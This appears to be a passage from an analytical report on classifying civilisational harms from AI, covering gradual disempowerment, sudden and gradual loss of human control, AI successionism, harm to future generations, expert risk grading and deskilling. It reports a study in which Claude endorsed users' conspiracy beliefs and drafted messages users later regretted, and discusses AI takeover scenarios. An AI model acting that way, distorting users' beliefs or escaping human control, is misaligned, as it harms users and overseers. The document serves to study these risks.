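- In politics, a government whose income doesn't depend on its citizens' work has less reason to represent them. Its AI-run bureaucracy might be very effective and still offer people no real way to participate.

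People who lose out in one of these areas can usually turn to another for protection. The most worrying part of the argument is that this protection would fail. In a country where AI companies pay nearly all the taxes, unemployed people could vote for a share of the profits, but the government would have more to fear from the companies than from them, and they could not threaten to strike. They could start a protest movement, but would have to organise it through media that AI systems fill with content and the government can influence. They could pay for newspapers and films that take their side only if they still had the money. A loss in one area thus removes the safeguard for the next, without any AI system having to rebel. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that alignment, or making each AI system do what its designers intend, would not be enough to prevent this.

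Kulveit and colleagues draw part of their evidence from rentier states, whose governments live on income from resources such as oil and so depend less on taxpayers. The comparison is reasonable, but the pattern has exceptions. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so the institutions a country starts with probably matter a great deal. Rentier states also need human soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, so they are a milder case than the one Kulveit and colleagues describe.

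### Objections and replies

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, treats technology as driving events and people as passive. He argues that their scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that improves them. Societies in these scenarios slide towards disaster without serious opposition, although people have often organised against changes they disliked. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people can choose whether to walk through.

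Jedlička also thinks that people will respond not only to what AI does but to what they expect of it. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its finances were sound. In the same way, the belief that AI is about to take over the economy could cause strikes, bans or political upheaval long before AI was capable of doing so. He uses the term "social singularity" for such a break in social life caused by the anticipation of very advanced AI.

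This is a good objection to treating either scenario as a forecast. It is a weaker objection to the claim that such a process could happen, because the argument for gradual disempowerment is partly about why opposition would weaken. Strikes and boycotts work while employers need workers and customers, so the outcome may depend on whether people resist early enough. Resistance may also be dangerous. Jedlička faults the scenarios for neglecting the possibility of major social conflict, and a civil war over automation would itself be a civilisational harm.

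A reader raised a different criticism of *Gradual disempowerment* in a discussion with some of its authors on the forum LessWrong. If AI systems really did what their users wanted, the reader argued, powerful people would ask them where events were heading, and the systems would warn them. Self-interest alone would then lead anyone about to lose power to act. One co-author replied that a warning may not be enough when each company or country is afraid of falling behind. Everyone might understand the danger and still go ahead because cooperating would require too great a sacrifice.

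Steven Byrnes also worries about what he calls the "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which is that an AI that satisfies the wishes of unwise people does not make them wise. Suppose half of the leaders let their AI advisers negotiate a treaty to slow a dangerous race, and the other half think the idea is stupid. The race continues, even though every adviser has done what its user wanted. Another reply in the discussion was that AI systems will mostly serve institutions, and that even prime ministers and chief executives often serve their institutions more than they direct them.

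Other critics expect power to go to a few people instead of to nobody. They argue that companies already work fairly well for their shareholders, so if AI made companies vastly richer, shareholders should become vastly richer too. One reader asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician would win an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the economy served machines. Others replied that owners may struggle to keep their share of an economy that is changing very fast, and that their property is only as safe as the state that protects it. These replies give reasons to doubt that shareholders are secure, but they don't explain step by step how shareholders would lose everything, as the reader had asked.

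Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, guesses that such outcomes are ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also doubts that handing decisions to AI is always bad, because people can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned AI might govern better and give them more effective control over their circumstances. He suggests that society could deal with the problems of gradual disempowerment as they emerge, whereas by the time a coup or an AI takeover is visible it may be too late. Davidson is right that a slow process gives people time to respond, but only if someone is monitoring it. A slow process can also pass the point of no return unnoticed, as in "The Production Web".

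The British monarchy is a useful test of both views. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, although he has no say in the rates, so a ruler can keep the title and lose the power. But Charles I lost his power in a civil war and was executed, and James II was driven out. Later monarchs gave up most of their remaining power with those examples in mind. If the comparison holds, disempowerment that looks gradual over centuries may include sudden, forcible losses of power.

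Which side is right about who ends up in charge matters less for a harm taxonomy, because all the outcomes under discussion would be civilisational harms. The reader who expected AI advisers to prevent complete disempowerment accepted that power might become extremely unequal and that most of the natural world might be destroyed. Another participant gave a combined chance of around 40% to "something in the ballpark of" gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and loss of democracy. These outcomes would need different entries, since a society ruled by a dictator can identify whom to remove, while a gradually disempowered society may not be able to.

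### Sudden and gradual loss of control

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes each risk along seven dimensions instead of assigning it to one causal category. Chin applies these dimensions to six risks, including the sudden and the gradual loss of human control. His definition of gradual loss follows Kasirzadeh, but his example is gradual disempowerment, so the comparison draws on both. His main text and summary differ in two places, and the table gives both answers.

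| Dimension | What it records | Sudden loss | Gradual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether someone meant to cause it | Variable | Unintentional |
| Competency | Whether the AI succeeds at something unwanted or fails at something wanted | Competent | Variable (text); competent (summary) |
| Entity | Whether it comes from humans, AI or both | AI | Variable |
| Polarity | Whether one agent causes it or several interact | Single-agent | Multi-agent |
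| Linearity | Whether it follows a direct path or involves feedback and cascades | Linear | Non-linear |
| Reach | Whether it stays with those involved or spills over to others | Internalised | Internalised |
| Order | Whether it is a direct effect or a consequence of one | First-order | Variable (text); first-order (summary) |

The clearest differences are in polarity and linearity. In the sudden case, one very capable system carries out a plan. Chin compares this to the Chilean coup of 1973, which ended 46 years of democratic rule and led to 17 years of dictatorship. In the gradual case, many systems interact, which he compares to the flash crash. The market fell within minutes, but the shift to automated trading that made this possible had taken years. The market recovered within half an hour, so the crash illustrates how a hidden weakness can build up but is not an example of permanent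 loss.

These differences affect prevention. For a sudden loss of control, Chin would act early, for example by halting development when a model comes close to automating AI research at a dangerous level. Acting early is difficult in the gradual case because the hazard is AI that is good at many kinds of work, which most people want. Most of the effort would have to come later, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people without jobs can still meet their basic needs. Probably the best argument for classifying by cause is that two routes to the same loss of control require action at different times and by different people.

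The entries for reach are less convincing. Chin uses "internalised" for harm that mainly stays with the people and organisations directly involved. But even a farmer who had never used a computer would lose his vote if elections stopped mattering, and he would die along with everyone else in the sudden case, so "externalised" seems to fit both better. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective, and he assigns no probabilities or severities. The seven dimensions also leave out how long a harm lasts and whether anyone can undo it.

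### One cause with many harms, and one harm with many causes

Classifying harm by cause can group very different losses together. Chin notes that AI-enabled surveillance by an authoritarian government has similar dimensions to a biological attack, because in both cases people deliberately misuse a capable system. The two might therefore share a category. That could help someone deciding who may buy powerful AI, but it wouldn't help someone who wants to know what a society has lost or how to rebuild it.

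The same loss can also fall under several types. Of the three countries described at the start of this section, the one with the general would be Type 6 in TASRA if his army had built the software. The one with the miscounted votes would probably be Type 3, and the one with the contest between parties Type 1. Anyone counting the countries that had lost free elections would have to check every type. The causes could also overlap in a single country, if the general used the miscount as his excuse for ending elections.

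Harm without a culprit is the hardest case for a scheme based on responsibility. Critch and Russell place it in Type 1, which they describe as a hedge in case their other five types do not cover everything. Most civilisational harm would fall into this type, including a dialect that fades because every voice assistant uses the standard language, an occupation that disappears through thousands of lawful purchases, and an economy that stops needing people. These harms have little in common except that nobody is primarily accountable, and they would call for quite different responses.

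A taxonomy can avoid much of this by recording causes separately from the harm and allowing more than one cause per harm. The entry for a lost craft could then list cheaper software, a government's decision to stop paying for apprenticeships, and customers' preference for the lower price, without having to blame any one of them.

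## Whether people not yet born can be harmed, and who decides what is a loss

If AI puts an end to a craft in 2060, people alive in 2130 will never have practised it. Hardly any of them would have been born if history had gone differently, so it is hard to name anyone who has lost something. They may not miss the craft either, and it isn't obvious why their great-grandparents' opinion of it should count for more than their own. Anyone who wants a category for harm across generations has to say who is harmed and who decides what counts as harm.

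### The non-identity problem

Suppose that in 2030 a country hands its courts, ministries and budget to AI systems. Services improve and taxes fall for two generations. By 2130 citizens live comfortably and are glad to be alive, but nobody knows how to run a government and citizens cannot change what the systems do. Keeping people in charge would have cost their great-grandparents a little money. Most people would say that the policy harmed the citizens of 2130, but Derek Parfit developed an argument that seems to show it harmed none of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* gives the general form of the argument, which applies to this case.

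1. Who a child is depends on which egg and sperm meet. If your parents had conceived a month later, or even a second later, they would very probably have had somebody else.
2. A policy that changes people's jobs, homes and routines also changes whom they meet and when they have children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* cites a European Commission finding that the Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to over a million babies, most of whom would very likely not exist without it.
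3. These changes spread. After a hundred years, almost nobody in the country is a person who would have existed if humans had stayed in charge.
4. A policy makes someone worse off only if she would otherwise have been better off. The citizens of 2130 would otherwise never have lived, and their lives are worth living.
5. So the policy made none of them worse off. If a choice can be wrong only when it is bad for somebody, and nobody else suffered, the policy was not wrong.

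In Parfit's example, a community uses up its natural resources, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse afterwards. He thought that such a large fall in the quality of life must give people some reason not to do it. David Boonin is one of a few philosophers who accept that using up the resources is not wrong. He suggests that it seems wrong only out of habit, because when people in ordinary life are badly off, something has usually made them so. But philosophers have distinguished between being badly off and being made so for decades, and most still think it wrong to use up the resources, so habit is probably not the explanation.

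The argument also does not apply to people already born when a policy is adopted. A girl born in 2025 exists whatever the government does in 2030, and if its policy leaves her unable to vote out a bad government at the age of 60, she is worse off than she would otherwise have been. Civilisational harm that unfolds over forty years harms many people like her. The problem arises for harm that continues after the death of everyone whose existence did not depend on the policy.

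### What the replies imply for the wording of a category

One reply is that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone in particular. Parfit compares two medical programmes. One treats unborn children for a disability, and the other advises women to wait two months before conceiving, so that they have different children who don't have it. Only the treatment makes any particular child better off, but Parfit thought this made no moral difference. On this impersonal view, the policy of 2030 was bad because the people of 2130 are worse off than the people who would have lived instead.

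If societies are compared by total wellbeing, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living can rank above a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Parfit called this the "repugnant conclusion". An AI-run state that increased its population tenfold might then count as an improvement, however little freedom each citizen had. A harm taxonomy can avoid this by comparing particular conditions, such as whether citizens can remove their government, rather than total wellbeing.

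Others reply that a policy harms someone if it causes her to live below some minimum standard, even if she could never have lived above it. The minimum might be enough food and shelter, but for a whole society, John Rawls's principle of "just savings" suggests a more useful one, which is what people need to set up and maintain just institutions. A similar reply appeals to rights. If an airline agent refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes and kills everyone on board, the refusal saved Smith's life but still wronged him. Similarly, the citizens of 2130 might have a right to self-government that the policy violated, even though they would not exist without it.

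Parfit objected that people who are glad to be alive might waive such a right, much as doctors assume that an unconscious patient would consent to surgery. But someone can be glad to exist and still have a legitimate complaint about the conditions they live in. A more practical objection is that any minimum is partly arbitrary and ignores losses above it. A thief who takes a rich man's second car clearly harms him, even though he remains far above any plausible minimum. *Intergenerational Justice* therefore recommends counting people as harmed if they fall below the minimum or are worse off than they would have been. By this standard, if a country slowly declines from an excellent democracy to a barely adequate one, the change harms the people alive at the time but, oddly, not their great-grandchildren, who live with the same institutions.

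A further reply is to look at what continues from one generation to the next. The country's parliament in 2130 is the same one that existed in 2030, so it has lost its powers whoever the citizens are. *Intergenerational Justice* describes a related duty not to wilfully destroy valuable inherited goods and practices. People today owe this duty to past and present people, and future people benefit. A taxonomy would need to leave out the word "wilfully", because it would excuse most of the drift that worries people about AI. It would also have to specify which institutions are worth keeping, since slavery was an inherited institution.

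| Reply | Wording for the invented case |
|---|---|
| Impersonal value | People in 2130 have less control over their government than whoever lived there would otherwise have had |
| Minimum standard or right | People in 2130 cannot remove those who govern them |
| Continuing institution | Parliament and the courts have lost powers that they had in 2030 |

The impersonal wording requires an estimate of how an entire century would have gone under a different policy. The other two require only observation, and they complement each other, because the wording about institutions covers decline that stays above the minimum and the wording about a minimum explains why the decline matters to people. Smuha uses Feinberg's definition of harm as a "setback" to an interest, which needs a reading of this kind before it can apply to people who were never better off.

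### When is a change in language or values a harm?

A minimum standard is less helpful for culture. People can feed themselves, vote and go to court in almost any language. According to *Intergenerational Justice*, we presumably don't violate future people's rights by failing to maintain valuable parts of our way of life for them. Many people still regard the death of a language as a loss. We can test whether they are right in at least three ways, and the decline of Irish shows how the tests differ.

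In 1800 Irish was still the everyday language of a large share of Ireland's population. The national schools set up from 1831 taught in English, and some teachers and parents punished children for speaking Irish. The famine of the 1840s, which hit the Irish-speaking west especially hard, killed about a million people and drove a similar number abroad. English also helped people find work in Dublin, Liverpool or Boston. By 1900 most families no longer spoke Irish to their children.

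One way to judge whether a change is a loss is to ask whether the people affected would endorse it. The answer depends on whom one asks and exactly what one asks them. Many Irish parents in 1850 wanted their children to speak English, but that is not the same as wanting them to lose Irish. Most Irish people today live in English and don't want to give it up, but many are sorry that they can't speak Irish well. A worse problem is that a change can shape the values by which people later judge it. MacAskill imagines a regime that designs its citizens never to want to rebel, and it would pass this test. Asking only the generation before the change could instead count an improvement as a loss, since most slave owners would have voted against abolition.

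One test is whether the change came about by manipulation or coercion. The decline of Irish partly fails this test, because beating a child for speaking Irish is coercion, but higher wages for English speakers are not, and nobody planned the famine as a language policy. The test concerns how a change happened, so it doesn't require anyone to predict what people will value in 2130. It also distinguishes a chatbot that secretly steers its users' politics from one that people openly consult and argue with. But it would not count the loss of a dialect that faded because every voice assistant used the standard language, since nobody need have deceived or forced anyone.

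One test of harm is whether later people could reverse the change. It is attractive because people who disagree about whether a change is good can often agree on whether it is reversible. But reversal can be much easier for one person than for a country. Irish has books, recordings and native speakers, so anyone who wants to learn it can do so in a few years. Irish governments have promoted it in schools since independence in 1922, yet in the 2022 census only about 72,000 people in the Republic said they spoke it every day outside education. The revival of Hebrew shows that a language can return to everyday use. Irreversibility is also not enough to make a change harmful, since most people would be glad if the abolition of slavery were irreversible.

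Coercion or manipulation is probably the best ground for calling a cultural change a harm, since it doesn't depend on whose values are right. How reversible the change is shows how much is at stake if that judgement is wrong. The most useful people to ask whether they endorse the change are those who have lived both ways, such as the bilingual villagers of 1880. Because the number of such people falls every year, somebody has to ask them while the change is still happening.

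### Would it be a loss if AI replaced humanity?

The most extreme version of this disagreement concerns AI systems taking over from humans altogether. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) quotes the news site Vox, which defines "AI successionists" as people who regard AI as "our rightful heir" and would hand the world over to it even if humanity went extinct. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) argues that such views have too much influence in the AI industry.

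Accelerationists believe that evolution tends towards greater intelligence and that people should not stand in its way. The computer scientist Rich Sutton has said that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that we should not resist it. He has also said human extinction would be acceptable if humans were holding the universe back from being as good as it could be. Guillaume Verdon, another accelerationist, thinks keeping the human form is too restrictive if the aim is to increase intelligence in the universe. Hendrycks regards this as a form of "might makes right". His objection seems fair, because something being likely to win doesn't show that it ought to.

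Utilitarians want to maximise wellbeing, whoever has it. If AI systems can be happy, and there could be vastly more of them than there are people, their happiness might outweigh everything humans stand to lose. Hendrycks considers utilitarians the greater threat because their view sounds compassionate and is more common among the industry's leaders. He cites Andrew Critch, the co-author of *TASRA*, who thinks roughly one in ten people working in AI would accept human extinction because they expect AI to be morally better than us, and about one in twenty because they expect it to be fitter to survive. These figures are Critch's estimates, not survey results.

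Hendrycks accepts that perhaps none of the influential people he names would endorse extinction, but he worries about trade-offs. For example, if the public voted to keep humans in control of every part of society, a utilitarian who thought that AI would govern better might see the vote as a harmful lock-in and release a system able to overturn it. As evidence that some people think this way, Hendrycks quotes the philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who would hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they are more likely than humans to answer moral questions correctly. He also quotes Tom Davidson's remark that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, but notes that Davidson was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not with democracy.

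Utilitarians have good replies to Hendrycks. They have strong reasons to keep humans alive and in charge for now, because nobody knows whether AI systems can feel anything, and a system that escaped human control might pursue goals that make nobody happy. They can also object that Hendrycks relies heavily on most people's revulsion at the idea of AI replacing humans, when popular moral opinion has often been wrong. Hendrycks instead proposes "Eigenism", which holds that people should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. This explains why humans may put humanity first, but it might also excuse caring very little about foreigners unless he restricts what counts as a connection.

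The replies to the non-identity problem also give different answers about a case in which people gradually and willingly stop having children and leave the world to billions of happy AI systems. Nobody falls below a minimum standard, and nobody is worse off than they would otherwise have been. If total wellbeing is all that matters, the result may even be an improvement. It is most clearly a loss if what matters is whether human institutions and practices continue, since all of them would end. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler adds a reason that concerns people already alive. Much of what we value, such as research into diseases or the upkeep of a tradition, makes sense only if other people will come after us.

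The working definition of civilisational harm counts the loss of human control as damage, so it already assumes Hendrycks's position. That is a reasonable choice for laws that human societies write for themselves, but it is a moral judgement. Anyone who writes a taxonomy should state this and specify who counts as human. Torres points out that many people who reject AI successionism still want "posthumans" to replace our species, provided they are transformed versions of us, such as minds uploaded to computers. Whether this would preserve or end human control depends on whether posthumans count as human.

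### What the international texts commit anyone to

Governments adopted the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* at a summit in September 2024. They pledged to safeguard the "needs and interests" of people who do not yet exist, and to preserve cultural diversity, languages and systems of knowledge. They also promised to pass on knowledge and skills through education and to manage the risks of new technologies, though the Declaration doesn't mention AI by name. To carry out these pledges, they agreed to make more use of forecasting and impact assessments. The General Assembly will review progress during its 83rd session, which begins in September 2028.

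The Declaration is an annex to a General Assembly resolution, the Pact for the Future, and such resolutions do not create legal duties for states. Two months before the summit, Surasky's *The Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) described the planned Pact as "a political, non-binding document". A government that let a language die could be embarrassed at the review, but nobody could sue it for breaking the Declaration.

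The *Maastricht Principles on The Human Rights of Future Generations* (2023) are far more demanding. Sandra Liebenberg, a professor of human rights law, chaired the group that drafted them, and experts from around the world signed them. According to the Principles, future generations are legally entitled to human rights, and states violate those rights if they develop or use AI systems that threaten them. Businesses must also check for such effects and prevent them. If there are reasonable grounds for concern, the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to go ahead, and it grows with the scale of the threat and the difficulty of repairing the harm. In the invented case, the government of 2030 would have had to show that its citizens' descendants could still govern themselves.

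Another principle forbids states from interfering with the "voluntary perpetuation" of a community's cultural legacy. The word "voluntary" makes this principle similar to the test for manipulation and coercion. A state school that punished children for speaking Irish would violate the principle, but parents who chose to bring up their children in English would not.

Basson, Liebenberg and colleagues respond to the non-identity problem in their *Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (2025). They argue that we can have duties to a class of people, such as the residents of Mumbai at the end of 2180, without knowing who will belong to it. This addresses our ignorance of who future people will be, but Parfit's argument would apply even if we knew their names. The *Commentary* gives a better response when it adds that present generations must not foreseeably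 deny those residents their fundamental rights, which amounts to a minimum standard for whoever exists.

According to PILA's *Signatories Adopt the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (2023), the Principles also entitle victims to restoration or, where that is impossible, compensation, and may require a state to apologise publicly. Compensation is usually meant to put a victim in the position she would have been in without the wrong. This is impossible for a citizen of 2130 who would not have existed without the wrong, so a court would have to bring her up to the minimum standard instead.

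The Principles themselves do not bind states. Maastricht University classes them as an expert opinion, and *Future Generations as Subjects of Human Rights*, from the Basque Country's ombudsman, Ararteko, calls them "soft law", meaning standards that courts and officials may draw on but need not follow. The drafters say the Principles partly restate obligations that already bind states and partly develop the law further. A judge could therefore enforce the existing obligations, but would first have to accept that they extend to people not yet born.

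## Whether slow and widespread harm can be measured and graded

Someone who accepts that people can harm later generations may still want to know how bad a particular loss would be. Governments cannot work on every risk at once, so they have to compare very different harms. They might have to judge, for example, whether it would be worse for a country to lose the officials who can apply the law without software or to suffer a cyberattack that closes its hospitals for a week. To choose well, they need a common scale and some evidence of where each harm belongs on it.

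### How 272 experts graded 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues tried to put all kinds of harm from AI on one scale. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times, anonymously, and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds. This lets experts correct misunderstandings and change their minds without backing down in front of prominent colleagues. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. Experts rated the severity only of risks on which they claimed expertise, so between 34 and 163 specialists rated each risk.

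For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. Someone who expected AI-enabled fraud to do substantial damage might put 60 points on "substantial", 25 on "severe" and the rest elsewhere. The experts did this once for "business as usual", in which nobody adds AI-specific safeguards, and once for a future with pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

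A rubric defined the five levels in the same ten areas of harm that Mylius first used to grade incidents. The table shows three of these areas.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
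| 3. Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression, undermining of institutions |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of institutions, authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

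Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. Dangerous AI capabilities had the highest average, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0% and power centralisation at 18.0%. With pragmatic safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%, including power centralisation at 11%, and none fell below 5%. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's web summary, points out that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable.

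These percentages are expert opinions, and they may well be too high. Many people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues, and here they rated their own specialities. Saeri and colleagues also cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes far higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did. In forecasting tournaments, estimates for catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, although one tournament's definition required 800 million deaths. Averages can also hide disagreement, and the panel disagreed most about the extremes. A risk averages 5% if one expert in ten gives it a 50% chance and the other nine give it none.

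### Does each level mean the same amount of harm?

Saeri and colleagues' most important caveat is that a level may not represent the same amount of harm in every area. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. At lower levels, the scale puts an authoritarian takeover on the same level as a loss of $100 million, roughly the price of one airliner, and election interference on the same level as a loss of $10,000. Hardly anyone would consider these harms equal if asked directly.

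This makes the 18% for power centralisation hard to interpret. Experts gave one answer per risk, covering all ten areas, so some may have thought mainly about elections and others about money. One expert justified a "severe" rating by describing how large companies could squeeze out AI start-ups and cost their investors between $100 million and $10 billion. Another pointed out that the ten largest companies, most of them now AI companies, made up 38% of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The category also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. The 18% therefore covers more than the chance of a permanent dictatorship, and it doesn't show how much of the probability concerns a lasting loss of self-government.

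The financial thresholds also caused problems. In a pilot test, the threshold for catastrophe was $10 billion. Saeri and colleagues raised it to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. A loss of $50 billion now falls between two levels. At least one expert seems to have had a different threshold in mind, writing in a comment on scams that the catastrophic level was $20 billion a year.

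Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi study to agree on which harms count as equivalent. Such a study would help, but people who disagree about how many deaths equal the loss of democracy may still disagree after three rounds. Researchers could instead collect a separate answer for each area of harm. That would show which experts had democracy in mind, but an expert who rated ten risks under both scenarios would have to fill in 200 distributions instead of 20.

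### Why overreliance ranked 8th as a concern and 20th by severity

The experts also each chose up to three risks that most concerned them. Power centralisation came second, and the loss of consensus reality (a shared sense of what is true) tied for fourth. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence and misplaced trust, came eighth but ranked only 20th by severity under business as usual.

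Part of the explanation may be that different people answered the two questions. All the experts could choose overreliance as a concern, but only the 111 who claimed expertise in it could rate its severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that a risk may seem more worrying to people outside the field. If so, the specialists' lower rating is probably the better guide.

They also suggest that the experts cared about something missing from the rubric, which may well be the loss of skill, judgement or independence, since none of the ten areas covers it. To give overreliance a high grade, an expert has to translate it into deaths, money or one of the other areas. One expert cited lawyers who had filed court papers containing material invented by AI, which could easily cost $10,000 in a single case. That cost has little to do with whether a country will still have lawyers who can spot such inventions.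 Another expert described overreliance as a gradual erosion of judgement that "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing" and is extremely hard to reverse once institutions depend on it. The rubric covers whether damage can be undone only in its environmental column and in its mention of lock-in under democratic norms.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture a security disaster than a gradual social change. Their data are public, so someone could test these explanations by looking only at the specialists' responses. If specialists also often chose overreliance as a concern but rated its severity low, the rubric would be the more likely explanation.

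The five-year window cannot explain the gap by itself, because both questions covered 2025 to 2030, but it does limit what we can learn from the severity grades about civilisational harm. Saeri and colleagues thought that a shorter period would tie experts too closely to current systems, and that a longer one would add a lot of uncertainty without making the results much more useful. Their choice is reasonable for a government planning its next budget. But a skill that takes 30 years to disappear will hardly have begun to do so by 2030, and an expert who predicts authoritarian lock-in by then is really forecasting the decades afterwards.

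One expert chose the loss of human agency as a top concern because the best chance of avoiding the worst outcomes might come within the survey's five-year window. A short window can therefore exclude a harm but include the only period in which people could have prevented it. A future survey could address this by also asking which changes will start by 2030 that people could not reverse by 2060.

### Adding reversibility and duration

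*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, by Javed Khan and Sharmila Rahman Prithula, proposes adding reversibility and duration to the grading of harm. It ranks its 11 categories of harm by how hard they are to undo. Environmental harm is the hardest, and financial or occupational harm is the easiest because people can get compensation or a new job. Social, cultural and political harm ranks sixth, since trust and institutions may take decades to rebuild. Duration can be short (temporary), medium (one to ten years) or long (generational or permanent). Khan and Prithula argue that a harm becomes much more serious when it is both lasting and irreversible.

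They also list "meta-harms", which are features of how harm develops. Several fit slow harm well, including long delays before damage appears, damage that is hard to see, and minor instances that add up to severe harm. Like Smuha, they allow for harm to shared interests, and their list of possible victims includes public institutions, democratic norms, languages, and shared ways of establishing the truth, such as journalism and peer review.

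Considering reversibility is useful, but the ranking is less so because it applies to whole categories. It rates damage to infrastructure as harder to reverse than physical or medical harm, although engineers can rebuild a bridge but cannot reverse a death. It rates occupational harm as the easiest to reverse, which is fair for one translator who retrains, but not for a country that has lost all its translators. Because reversibility varies from case to case, assessors would do better to estimate how long each loss would take to repair and what the repair would require. The scale for duration also needs more steps, since a loss that lasts 15 years is neither medium nor generational.

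How much severity, duration and reversibility should count depends on one's moral theory, as Khan and Prithula recognise. Utilitarians care a lot about duration because suffering adds up. People who judge acts by whether they break a duty may think rigging an election is just as wrong even if a court orders a new vote the following month. Combining the three features into one score would mean taking a side in this dispute. Khan and Prithula present their work as a step towards a quantitative method, but for civilisational harm it is probably better to keep the three separate, so that readers can see which makes a harm serious.

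### Distorted beliefs in conversations with a chatbot

No scale is much use without data, and incident databases contain only what somebody has reported. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, went straight to the conversations. Several of them work at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, and they analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with it between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for three ways in which talking to an AI system could leave someone less in charge of their own life:

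- Distorted beliefs, as when Claude confirms a user's suspicion that intelligence agencies are following him.
- Delegated moral judgements, as when Claude declares a user's partner "toxic" and she accepts the verdict.
- Delegated actions, as when a user sends a message that Claude wrote to end a relationship, word for word.

A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Its grades were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because grading a moderate case as mild would still count as agreement.

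About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs. Signs that a user had actually been misled, such as acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed, appeared in 0.048%. In another 0.018%, users had acted in ways that did not reflect their own values, and many of them said they regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted. The true rates are probably higher, because most people who regret a message don't return to tell the chatbot. At 100 million conversations a day, even a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations with severe potential.

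Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations on which users had left feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe cases became more common, especially after May 2025. This might reflect a change in the models, in how much people trust them, or in who leaves feedback, and the data are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Users also gave such conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that tracked only customer satisfaction could mistake this harm for an improvement.

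These findings fall far short of showing societal harm. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they could not follow a person for a year, let alone a population. They also did not compare these users with people who took the same problems to a friend or a search engine, which can mislead people too. To show societal harm, researchers would have to connect such conversations to something people share, such as how voters judge evidence or how juries reach verdicts. Sharma and colleagues suggest one possible connection to gradual disempowerment. Before AI replaces people at work, teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and if the people in those teams no longer act on their own values, less and less of the economy and culture will reflect human values.

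The study's rates may be its most useful contribution to a harm taxonomy. Gomez and colleagues propose that regulators respond to unusual changes in the rate of harm. To do that, regulators need to know the normal rate, which they cannot get from incident reports. Other developers could publish the same figures every few months, ideally with outsiders checking the grades.

### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

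The best direct evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. According to the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres and looked only at examinations done without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%). This fall of six percentage points, or about a fifth in relative terms, is almost certainly the decline of "about 6%" that Bengio and colleagues mention.

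Nobody assigned patients or periods at random, however, so a change in season or in the kind of patient could explain some of the fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after they no longer had it. The table shows how often they found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) at least five millimetres across.

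| Group | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. Three of the experienced doctors got worse and three got better.

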